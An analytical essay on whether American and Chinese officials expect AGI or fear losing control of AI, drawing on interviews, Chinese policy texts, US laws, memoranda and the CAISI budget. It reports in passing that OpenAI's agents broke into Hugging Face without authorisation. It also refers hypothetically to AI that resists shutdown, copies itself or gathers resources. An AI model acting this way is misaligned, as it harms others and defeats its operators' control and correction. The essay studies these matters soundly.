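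The two men also describe the purpose of America's lead differently from their anonymous colleagues. Buchanan wanted to spend the lead "on safety and coordination", possibly with China, though he said this was his own view. Biden's order on AI offered to work with competitors on safety, and the Geneva talks took place, so at least some people in the White House took the idea seriously. But the anonymous officials gave Axios the China-first version while they were still in their jobs and did not expect to be named, so their account is probably the better guide to the White House as a whole.

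### The Trump White House in Ball's account

Ball is the best source on the Trump administration's beliefs in 2025. Asked how many officials were convinced about AGI, he said a good number thought AI would be "super transformative" and a good number expected it to "peter out". He would not estimate the proportions, because the people who ended up working with him were probably the convinced ones.

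Ball noticed a change on the political right while he was in office. A year earlier, he said, many conservatives would have dismissed loss of control and alignment as "lefty doomer stuff". Then they began to worry that AI systems would be biased against them, so they had to ask how anyone knows what values a system has and whether it will do what people want. Platformer instead links the change among officials to the release of a powerful new model. The two accounts are compatible if Ball was describing an early interest in AI systems' values, mostly outside government, and Platformer was describing a later alarm about their capabilities.

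Ball also said that even at the White House he didn't know "tremendously more" about what happened inside the leading laboratories than his interviewer did. Buchanan said the Pentagon understood earlier technologies because it had paid for them, but it did not pay for AI. He said the laboratories told officials that AI was coming sooner than they thought and that they should get ready. Much of what these governments knew about AGI therefore came from the companies building it, as it did for von der Leyen.

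In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, from June 2026, Ball calls the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan a "hermeneutics exercise" (hermeneutics is the interpretation of texts). He says he wrote it for the Washington of the day while hoping for a slightly more "AGI-pilled" one in future. If so, he expected more from AI than the plan shows. But nobody can confirm that from the plan, because he would have left those expectations out deliberately, and he may be overstating in hindsight how subtle he was.

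Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and regards AI-aided bioweapons research as "a real threat model, obviously". Ball is nonetheless among the best-known sceptics of AI regulation, so inferring his beliefs from his policy positions would give the wrong answer.

### Two disputes over what happened

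In a clip that Klein played, the investor Marc Andreessen, who later advised Trump, says that senior Biden White House staff told him in May 2024 about their plans for a second term. He says they wanted two or three large companies to build AI under direct government control, with no start-ups. If that is true, some officials took AI's power far more seriously than their public record suggests.

Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once, and that they had talked about start-ups and competition. He didn't directly confirm or deny the story, but pointed to the administration's record. Sullivan told Axios that his own conversation with Andreessen had "a very different tone", and that Andreessen had reasonably urged him to think about the benefits of having the world run on American AI. The three men may be describing different meetings.

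A report the administration published in about July 2024 supports Buchanan's account. It concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. Officials who meant to end start-ups and free releases would probably not have published that conclusion two months after saying so. Klein, who talks to both groups, had heard calls for such controls from AI safety advocates but not from the administration. The report doesn't settle the matter, because Andreessen was describing plans for a second term that never came.

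The other dispute is about Ball's role in the Action Plan. He told Statecraft that he "personally held the pen" for most of the work on it, which let him decide between agencies that wanted different things. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (June 2026) reported that he would lead a new team there. White House officials then told the New York Post that he had exaggerated his part. According to SmarterX's summary of the Post's report, three officials described him as a junior to mid-level analyst whose superiors regularly ignored his ideas, and one called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant".

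Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that the complaints came while a senior official and an adviser were attacking Ball's views on regulation. That gave the officials a motive to belittle him, while Ball was building a career on his role and had a motive to overstate it. Both versions could be largely true, because a junior analyst can draft a plan while his superiors overrule him. In that case the plan's wording is poor evidence of Ball's beliefs, and he formed his impression of the administration without attending many of the important meetings.

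### Who gives these interviews, and why

Buchanan phoned Klein, and Sullivan phoned Axios. Understanding AI notes that Buchanan had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and "anyone who will listen". This does not make either man insincere, but it means the record consists of people who wanted to raise the subject. Interviewers are also unlikely to invite former officials who never thought about AGI. The officials who expected AI to "peter out" appear only in Ball's description of them.

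The interviewers also influence what officials say in these interviews. Klein began by telling listeners that he thought the people warning him were right, and The Cognitive Revolution's host opened by asking Sullivan how "AGI-pilled" he was. Such openings would make it easier for a guest who had doubted near-term AGI in office to recall having taken it seriously.

Later events also affect what people remember. In August 2025, Sullivan discussed AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, and said he had called technologists to ask how credible it was. It appeared in April 2025, after he had left office, so his interest in it is not evidence of what he thought as national security adviser. He also admits that he used AI tools much less when he was in government, although early demonstrations had impressed him. Buchanan said in late 2025 that many of the hypotheses he held in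 2021 "have come true". His 2020 article shows that he did hold the main one, but people looking back on a success tend to forget their failed predictions.

Jobs are the most obvious and most easily documented source of bias. Klein introduced Buchanan in March 2025 as someone with no connection to an AI laboratory, but by late 2025 Buchanan was disclosing that he did some advising for Anthropic and other companies. The Aspen Security Forum lists Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, as Anthropic's head of national security policy. Buchanan also named three intelligence leaders who "got this", and one of them, the former CIA deputy director David Cohen, now sits on an Anthropic advisory council. Buchanan mentions eight people, including himself, as having understood AI early, and these three have ties to Anthropic.

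The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior Biden adviser, brought Buchanan in from a Georgetown research centre under a law that lets outside institutions lend staff to the government. According to the Examiner, both men already had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people have called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

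The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, has counted 98 senior Biden staff who moved to AI companies. The total includes moves to Amazon and Meta, where many jobs have little to do with AGI, so it overstates how many of these people have pay that depends on AGI. The group's separate count for Anthropic is 14.

These ties are a reason to discount some claims more than others. A former official who advises an AI company has an interest in saying that AI is powerful and that government needs help with it. Buchanan had no obvious interest in admitting that the White House had no plan for mass unemployment, or that he did not know whether AGI would come within four years, so those admissions are the most credible parts of his account. He made them before he disclosed any advisory work, and his views changed little afterwards, which suggests that companies more often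 hire officials who already believe in AI's importance than change officials' minds. This hiring still distorts the record, because it gives believers a reason to keep talking about AGI that doubters do not have.

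## What can be learned about Chinese officials' views

Chinese officials do not give interviews like Buchanan's or Sullivan's, and no serving or retired Chinese leader seems to have publicly named a year for AGI or a probability of catastrophe. The official record shows that the leadership thinks the state must oversee AI risk but talks much more about putting AI to use. Analysts who read the same documents disagree about whether Xi Jinping expects anything like AGI soon.

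### No polls and no hostile questions

No independent pollster is known to have asked Chinese officials about AGI. A survey like IST's depends on officials giving an outside organisation estimates that their superiors have not approved, and any answers might reflect caution more than belief. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, has no opposition party to question ministers or company heads in public, so its transcripts contain nothing like Neal Dunn's unscripted "I am not sure I feel a lot better".

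Word counts are also less useful for learning what Chinese officials think. British peers who used the same phrases about superintelligence had often got them from a campaign group, whereas the Communist Party's leadership has usually settled the wording that Chinese officials share, and repeating it is part of their job. Even a thousand speeches may therefore reflect only one opinion, which the speakers may not hold themselves.

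Foreign reporters can ask questions at the foreign ministry's briefings, but they learn little. On 8 October 2026, a Bloomberg reporter asked when a new AI dialogue with the United States would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site.

### How analysts read an official text

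Specialists first look at who issued a text, because a decision of the Party's Central Committee binds every ministry, while a technical committee's guidance may not be binding at all. They compare its set phrases with earlier versions, since drafters seldom change established wording by accident. They also note which experts the leaders invited to brief them, and check whether a warning was included in a plan that requires an official to act on it.

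Most of these methods can be tried on the "collective study sessions" of the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top officials. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) explains that an outside academic or government expert leads a discussion on a chosen subject, and that the choice can indicate what the leaders think important. The session on 25 April 2025 was the first about AI since 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture, and Xi spoke at the end. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk calls the published version of Xi's remarks one of "precious few utterances direct from the General Secretary himself on AI".

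Outsiders know Xi's remarks mainly through the state news agency, Xinhua. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists hosted at Stanford, describes Xinhua's report as the most extensive public account of the session, as was also the case in 2018. The report includes Xi's conclusions but not what Zheng told the Politburo, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lecture covered AGI or whether any member asked about it.

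Translation adds to the difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "AI safety" in an official text can refer to AI escaping human control, leaked data or chatbots that contradict the Party. The usual word for loss of control is just as broad, as the Tsinghua glossary found. The term for AGI is also ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to value the development of *tongyong* AI and to guard against its risks. Some translators write "artificial general intelligence", which suggests that the leadership had endorsed the goal of the American laboratories. Others write "general-purpose AI", a term that already covered ChatGPT, which suggests that the leadership was responding to a popular product.

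### What the main texts contain

| Text | Issued by | Wording on risk | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi, at a summit for foreign leaders | AI should always remain under human control | A proposal to other countries |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Party Central Committee | Set up a system to oversee AI safety | Binds Party and state |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | A national standards committee | AI might one day copy itself, gather resources and compete with people for control | Voluntary |
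| National emergency response plan, February 2025 | Central Committee and State Council (the cabinet) | Names AI safety among the matters authorities must prepare for | Binds officials |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi | Calls for laws, rules and monitoring of risks | An instruction to officials |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | The same committee | Makes preventing loss of control a principle | Voluntary |

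The committee with the least authority wrote most clearly about machines escaping human control. Its 2024 list resembles those in Western papers on the subject, and only someone who had studied that literature would have written it, so some Chinese experts close to the regulators take the idea seriously. The Central Committee's decision included only one clause about AI safety, but it covered more than 300 reforms and treated most of them as briefly, so the lack of detail is not evidence that the leaders rejected the idea.

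The drafters put the clause in a passage on public safety, near food, medicines and biosecurity, rather than in the passages on technology and industry. This suggests that they saw AI as a hazard for the state to manage. The emergency plan also suggests this, and it is harder to dismiss as rhetoric because provincial and city governments base their own plans on it. But officials, like RAND's contingency planners, can prepare for an AI emergency without thinking it likely, and a power failure caused by faulty software would also count as one.

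Xi's remarks on AI in April 2025 combined ambition with caution. The summary in CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), first covers the importance of achieving superiority in AI and improving domestic chips and software, then his call for new laws and risk monitoring. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that he asked officials to mobilise resources nationwide, become self-reliant and put practical application first.

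### An old phrase in a new year

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026 that AI should stay "under human control", and that he said so again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The phrase had already appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so it did not originate as a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had also warned the Security Council in July 2023 against letting AI become a "runaway horse", and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration that November. Xi's 2026 statements therefore show that China's official position had not changed, and perhaps that he thought it worth repeating to a president who disagreed.

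Officials did change whom they held responsible. In April 2025 Xi called AI an international public good and spoke of helping developing countries build their abilities, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. At the White House he said that China and the United States, as major AI powers, had the ability and the responsibility to develop and control the technology well. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated this to two American visitors on 23 October, calling the two countries the "first tier" in AI and proposing that they discuss global rules and standards, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026). Beijing may have come to think the danger lies with the two leaders of the field. The description also flatters China by ranking it as the equal of the United States.

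Chinese officials still address other audiences differently. At the Security Council in September, after Altman and Amodei warned of losing control, the dpa-AFX headline on China's reply was about rejecting a "quest for digital hegemony".

### One agreement with two names

As Xi's visit ended on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the talks. The two governments published such an agreement a day later.

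Washington called the planned U.S.-China talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced "a dialogue on artificial intelligence", and the Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, according to Reuters, but neither Chinese name for the dialogue includes it.

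The two accounts otherwise match. Both describe the sides exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, meeting again in November and setting up a channel for AI incidents. Only days earlier, Trump had declared "superintelligence" the American word for AI in general, so Beijing's refusal to accept it is not evidence of whether its officials think machines will surpass people. Accepting it would have meant adopting a rival's official vocabulary, which few governments would do for any technology.

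The choice of negotiators is more informative. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes AI talks held during trade consultations that month. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both handle economic policy, chaired the talks, and the next round was being prepared through the same trade channel, according to United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper. A government whose greatest fear was an AI escaping human control would want its security services and technical experts in charge, though it might use the trade channel simply because it works.

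The incident channel is modest evidence that Chinese officials believe AI emergencies are possible. But the line costs very little, the Americans announced it first, and it isn't clear which incidents would count. Lianhe Zaobao reports that in early October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster suggested the dialogue could work on standards for classifying and grading AI risks. If the two sides agreed on grades, outsiders could see whether Chinese officials rank an AI that resists shutdown above, say, a large fraud.

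It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met on 19 November, and both accounts of that day mention AI, but this summit was separate from the dialogue. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue, but no report that it took place seems to have appeared by 4 December. The officials may have met quietly, or they may have postponed the meeting after Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November.

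After Shenzhen, Bessent also told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither side included this in a written statement. Xi may well have said something similar, since it fits his formula. Without a Chinese text, however, Bessent's remark is evidence of what he understood Xi to accept, and Beijing can later interpret the exchange as it likes. VOA also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who says that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. That aim gives commanders a reason to limit human involvement.

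### Do Chinese leaders expect AGI?

The argument that Chinese leaders take AGI seriously is based on their ambitions for AI. Xi wants China to "seize the initiative and gain the advantage" in AI, as translated by the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, and he has asked the whole country to help. In February 2025 he invited Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. Liang says openly that his company's goal is AGI, so the leadership has at least heard the idea from someone it respects. Some members of the US Congress, such as Raja Krishnamoorthi, go further and say that China is pushing to dominate AGI.

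A government would want the best chips and software for factories, weapons and exports even if it did not expect AGI soon. China's conduct on chips also fits poorly with a belief that AGI is near. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that American licences let them buy, while China built its own. Leaders who expected computing power to decide the course of the century within a few years should have wanted every chip on offer. But Beijing may distrust a supplier that Washington can cut off, and Chinese firms were also renting computing power in data centres abroad. Bessent also had reason to say this, because he was defending his government's controls.

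### Or mainly want to spread AI through the economy?

The best evidence for this reading is what the leaders tell their own officials to do. Xinhua's headline on the April 2025 session included the instruction to stay oriented towards applications. The government's annual work report that year reaffirmed "AI+", a programme for putting AI into industries and services, as policycn's *Politburo studies AI developments* (2025) notes. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for how widely people use AI, not how capable it becomes: adoption of AI agents and smart devices should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The government's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan is more ambitious, and DigiChina notes that it sets targets for developing and governing AI as far out as 2030. Its goal for that year is for China to lead the world in AI, which could happen without anyone having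 built AGI.

Xi seems to think about control in a similarly practical way. According to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), he appeared to regard AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet when the Politburo studied internet management in November 2025. A leader preoccupied with AI that could outthink the people in charge of it would probably worry about giving it such a sensitive job. Still, a country can spread today's AI while pursuing AGI, and one short of advanced chips has good reason to stress today's AI in public, whatever it hopes for from AGI.

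### Or use safety language for diplomacy?

Chinese diplomats often raise AI safety together with a complaint about American restrictions. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI and, in the same point, opposed turning technology into a security and political matter. Three days later, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain pact between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles (China News Service, 2026). Xi's 2023 initiative contains nearly the same objection. Sada Elbalad (2026), an Egyptian news site, reports that in a joint statement in Beijing in November 2026, China and the Netherlands backed a role for the UN in governing military AI and agreed to keep talking about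 export controls. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that advanced chip factories depend on.

Beijing had much to gain from the Shenzhen summit. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Calling for safeguards at a summit China was hosting also made Xi look more responsible than Trump, a contrast Euronews drew in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

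Diplomacy can't fully explain Chinese statements about AI risk, because the Party also writes about the subject for its own officials. The plenum decision and the emergency plan give domestic agencies work to do, and neither would win a concession on chips. Because *anquan* covers so much, some of these texts may be about censorship and data leaks, including the plenum's single clause. That reading doesn't fit the standards committee's work, because its experts listed self-copying machines among the risks in 2024, two years before the two governments set up their dialogue.

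## What budgets, laws and strategy documents imply

A government that expected human-level AI within a few years would presumably plan, spend and legislate differently from one that did not, but the two would also do many of the same things. A strategy, law or budget line is therefore evidence of that expectation only if it would have been less likely without it.

### How much an omission counts

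Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an agency expects AGI by 2030. The agency then publishes an AI strategy that never mentions AGI. Agencies that do expect AGI might leave it out 70 percent of the time, because the term is contested and sounds like science fiction. Agencies that don't expect it might leave it out 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.21 / 0.84 = 0.25

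The estimate falls only from 30 to 25 percent, because strategies usually omit AGI in either case. Had the strategy mentioned AGI, the same assumptions would have raised the estimate to 56 percent (0.09 / 0.16). A mention is therefore much stronger evidence than an omission, provided that belief is the only reason to include one.

The 70 percent is a guess, but two cases suggest it isn't too high. Ben Buchanan was advising the White House on AI when it issued a long memorandum on AI and national security in October 2024. The memorandum doesn't contain the term AGI, but five months later Buchanan said AGI-like systems were quite likely by January 2029. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 doesn't contain the term either, and Dean Ball, who says he drafted most of it, has said he expected more from AI than the plan shows.

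When several strategies leave out AGI, the omissions are also not independent evidence, because drafters copy one another's vocabulary and clear their texts with the same offices. Four independent omissions in a row would lower the estimate from 30 to about 14 percent, but in practice the fourth adds little to the first.

### One law that names AGI

Of five important American documents from 2024 to 2026, only an act of Congress names AGI, and none uses the phrase "loss of control".

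| Document | Names AGI? | Closest passage to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum, October 2024 | No | Tests of whether models can act maliciously by themselves |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | Research on controlling systems that people poorly understand |
| Defence act, section 1535, December 2025 | Four times, without a definition | People's ability to override AI |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | No | Acceptance of "imperfect alignment" |
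| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | No | A requirement that AI be "steerable, and controllable" |

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) orders the Pentagon to set up a committee of its most senior officials, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for AI that approaches or reaches AGI, and analyse "across multiple time horizons" the technologies that might produce it, which amounts to a request for timelines. It must also assess whether commanders will be able to override AI. Two of the section's four mentions of AGI concern adversaries pursuing or using it.

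Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that the defence act is one of the few bills Congress has to pass every year and that this one had nearly two dozen AI provisions. Most members voted for the act for reasons unrelated to section 1535, so the section's mention of AGI is evidence about the few people who wrote it or fought for it, not that Congress expects AGI.

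Lobbying weakens the evidence further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* counts the section among the advocacy group's successes. If campaigners can get a term into a law whether or not its drafters believe in it, the mention loses most of its value as evidence. Suppose a mention is 40 percent likely if the drafters hold the belief and 30 percent likely if they don't. The estimate then rises from 30 percent to only 36 percent, rather than 56 percent.

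An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), introduced in July, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress Docket's *S. 2604* lists the same two chairs and the same deadline of 1 April 2026. By December the body had become the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, although AGI stayed in its list of duties. The vaguer name was perhaps meant to avoid ridicule or to give the committee a broader subject.

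Congress gave the committee few resources relative to its duties. Basumallik and colleagues note that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that it existed, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on the committee and suggested that it focus on competition with China.

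The committee's end date of 31 December 2027 is weak evidence of when Congress expects AGI, because lawmakers often put end dates on such bodies out of habit. The median respondent to the 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology expected AGI around 2032. If Congress shared that view and wanted the Pentagon to keep preparing, it had reason to let the committee run longer. It would have had reason to fund the committee if it expected AGI by 2027.

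Section 1533 of the act is slower still, giving the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues note that this could leave out some of the most powerful systems, which may have few users. The drafters were probably thinking more about software that many employees use, and how fast the Pentagon can work, than about a single very capable system.

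### Biden's tests and Trump's control research

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) contains the clearest sign of concern about autonomous AI in any of the four executive documents. In it, President Biden ordered the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before release. The tests were to show whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

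Rivalry with China does not explain the last two items well. An official who saw AI as a tool that spies or terrorists might misuse would have listed only weapons and cyberattacks. AI that builds more capable AI is central to most accounts of how superintelligence might arrive, so at least one drafter probably knew those accounts and took them seriously enough to ask for a test.

The same drafters were more conventional about the government's own use of AI. They listed nine risks that agencies should manage, including privacy harms, discrimination, leaked data and staff who trust AI too much. The list does not include an AI acting against its operators. On timing, they wrote only that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating".

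Biden signed the memorandum 12 days before the 2024 election, and the 180 days allowed for the tests ended on 22 April 2025, three months after he left office. An outgoing administration can easily order ambitious work that its successor will have to do, although the drafters could not have known who that successor would be.

The Trump administration gave a different reason for studying control. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to predict. It recommends that the Pentagon's research agency lead a programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control and robustness. The programme's stated purpose is to make AI usable in defence, where unpredictable systems can cost lives.

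The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces, begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Someone who wanted only to beat China would recommend the same research as someone who feared AI would escape control, so the programme is weak evidence that its drafters had that fear.

Precaution explains another recommendation better than rivalry does. The drafters didn't predict mass unemployment, but they asked a new hub in the Labor Department to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels" on jobs. Making the recommendation cost almost nothing, and Congress would have to fund anything large.

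### Speed at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) is known for its line that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not define alignment. Elsewhere in the memo, "aligned" and "aligns" mean only that one policy agrees with another. The line also comes in a paragraph about adoption rates and cycle times, so he could have meant that offices should not wait until they all agree. But because the document is about AI, he more likely meant AI that does not do quite what people intend. On that reading, Hegseth accepted that the military would use AI that was not fully under control.

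His orders fit that reading. He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to speed, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

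This is fairly good evidence that Hegseth was not very worried about losing control of AI, since a worried official would be unlikely to have called testing an obstacle. It is much weaker evidence about his timeline. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 and trusted engineers to keep it obedient would want the newest models quickly, but so would someone who thought of AI as ordinary software that goes out of date. His only forecast was that AI would redefine military affairs "over the next decade".

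Inertia also explains part of the document. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that it was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years. The strategy's order to catalogue and share data repeats instructions from May 2021. The department would probably have published something about accelerating AI in 2026 whatever its leaders believed about AGI.

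### What "controllable" means in the June memorandum

President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum, including its order to test for autonomous malicious behaviour, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum requires that AI in national security work be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. Both terms are common in AI safety research, and Biden's memorandum defined neither. Agencies must also prioritise research on them.

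This does not necessarily reflect more concern about loss of control than Biden showed, even though the definition of controllability is close to the reverse of the European Union's definition of loss of control. Any engineer would want to monitor and correct a system that soldiers depend on, including a radar.

The next clause is more specific. It requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which troops depend. Fudan University reports that analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, link the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. The drafters feared that a company would switch the AI off, but seven weeks later, after the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress proposed requiring companies to be able to do so.

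The memorandum's definition of an AI incident covers degraded performance and lost data, including from malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face five weeks after the memorandum do not fit this definition easily, because nothing had degraded their performance. The drafters apparently had in mind AI that works badly, rather than AI that competently does something its operators never authorised.

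Outside readers disagree about what the administration's June directives show.

- Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious government. He reads the memorandum together with an executive order of 2 June. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), that order asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access.
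- Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as putting the speed of adoption ahead of governance.
- EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is the reaction of a privacy group, which thinks the memorandum's assurances about rights are empty.

The first reading depends mostly on the order and the other two on the memorandum, so all three can be partly right. Early access to new models suggests that officials thought a company might release something dangerous. The order's focus on cybersecurity suggests that they had cybersecurity risks in mind.

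Nobody outside government can read all of these texts. Biden's memorandum and Hegseth's strategy have classified annexes, and Trump's memorandum promises one. An agency that had a plan for AGI, or for a model that resisted shutdown, might well put it there. This is another reason not to lower an estimate much when a public strategy leaves out AGI.

### The money for testing

The AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. NIST (2026) lists five areas for the centre: helping American AI spread at home, shaping international conditions in its favour, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control is not one of them, though work on secure deployment could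 include it.

Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, set out the administration's plans for the agency. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 11.0 | 28.0 |
| NIST laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 |
| Advice service for manufacturers | 175.0 | 0 |
| Local projects chosen by Congress | 663.2 | 0 |
| NIST in total | 1,847.1 | 854.0 |

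The White House asked to multiply the centre's budget by two and a half while cutting the budget of its parent agency, NIST, by more than half. Much of that cut comes from local projects requested by members of Congress, but the rest of NIST's budget would still shrink by 28 percent. A default cut would have reduced the centre's budget along with everything else, so someone must have decided that testing AI mattered more than most of what NIST does.

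That person's beliefs are less clear. According to Gates and Szakal, the money is for American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and the centre is to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse Chinese models and assess "the state of AI progress". Industrial policy and rivalry with China explain most of this. Only the last item is close to being about AGI, and an official who asks for that assessment presumably isn't sure how fast AI is progressing.

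The request implies little about belief in extinction risk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the testing centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Many people wanted the centre because of existential risks, but Kratsios supported it less than four months after dismissing those risks at the UN Security Council.

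Lobbying also played a part. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it led a coalition of two dozen advocacy groups, universities and AI companies that asked for more NIST funding. Companies can want a competent government tester because its approval helps them sell, or because they would rather deal with one federal body than many state ones.

Sources describe the 2026 funding differently. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement accompanying the law, in which Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of it for the centre. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House describe the $10 million as allocated, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the $55 million as a maximum. Gates and Szakal put the centre's budget at $11 million.

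In 2023 Rishi Sunak cited £100 million for the taskforce that became Britain's AI Security Institute. That was a starting sum, not an annual budget, but it was roughly ten times what the American centre received for 2026. The institute's spending is also more directly connected to loss of control, which ministers describe as one of its priorities. But Sunak promised almost ten times the £100 million for a supercomputer. Like the American government, the British government put far more money into AI capacity than into checking AI, as a government would if it mainly expected growth.

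Public spending on AI in the United States is hard to total, because agencies buy it through ordinary software, cloud and weapons contracts. The 2024 Senate roadmap at least shows that senior senators thought $32 billion a year was reasonable for AI research outside defence. The testing centre's whole budget for 2026 is about 0.03% of that.

### What an insurer would pay

Officials can also fund safety work as insurance against something they think unlikely. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million or a little more when they weigh safety rules. At $10 million, a catastrophe that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion. A centre that costs $28 million would then be worth funding if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by one in 3.6 million. Anyone who thinks such an event is possible at all could support the request, so support for it doesn't show whether an official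 puts the risk at 10 percent or one in 10,000.

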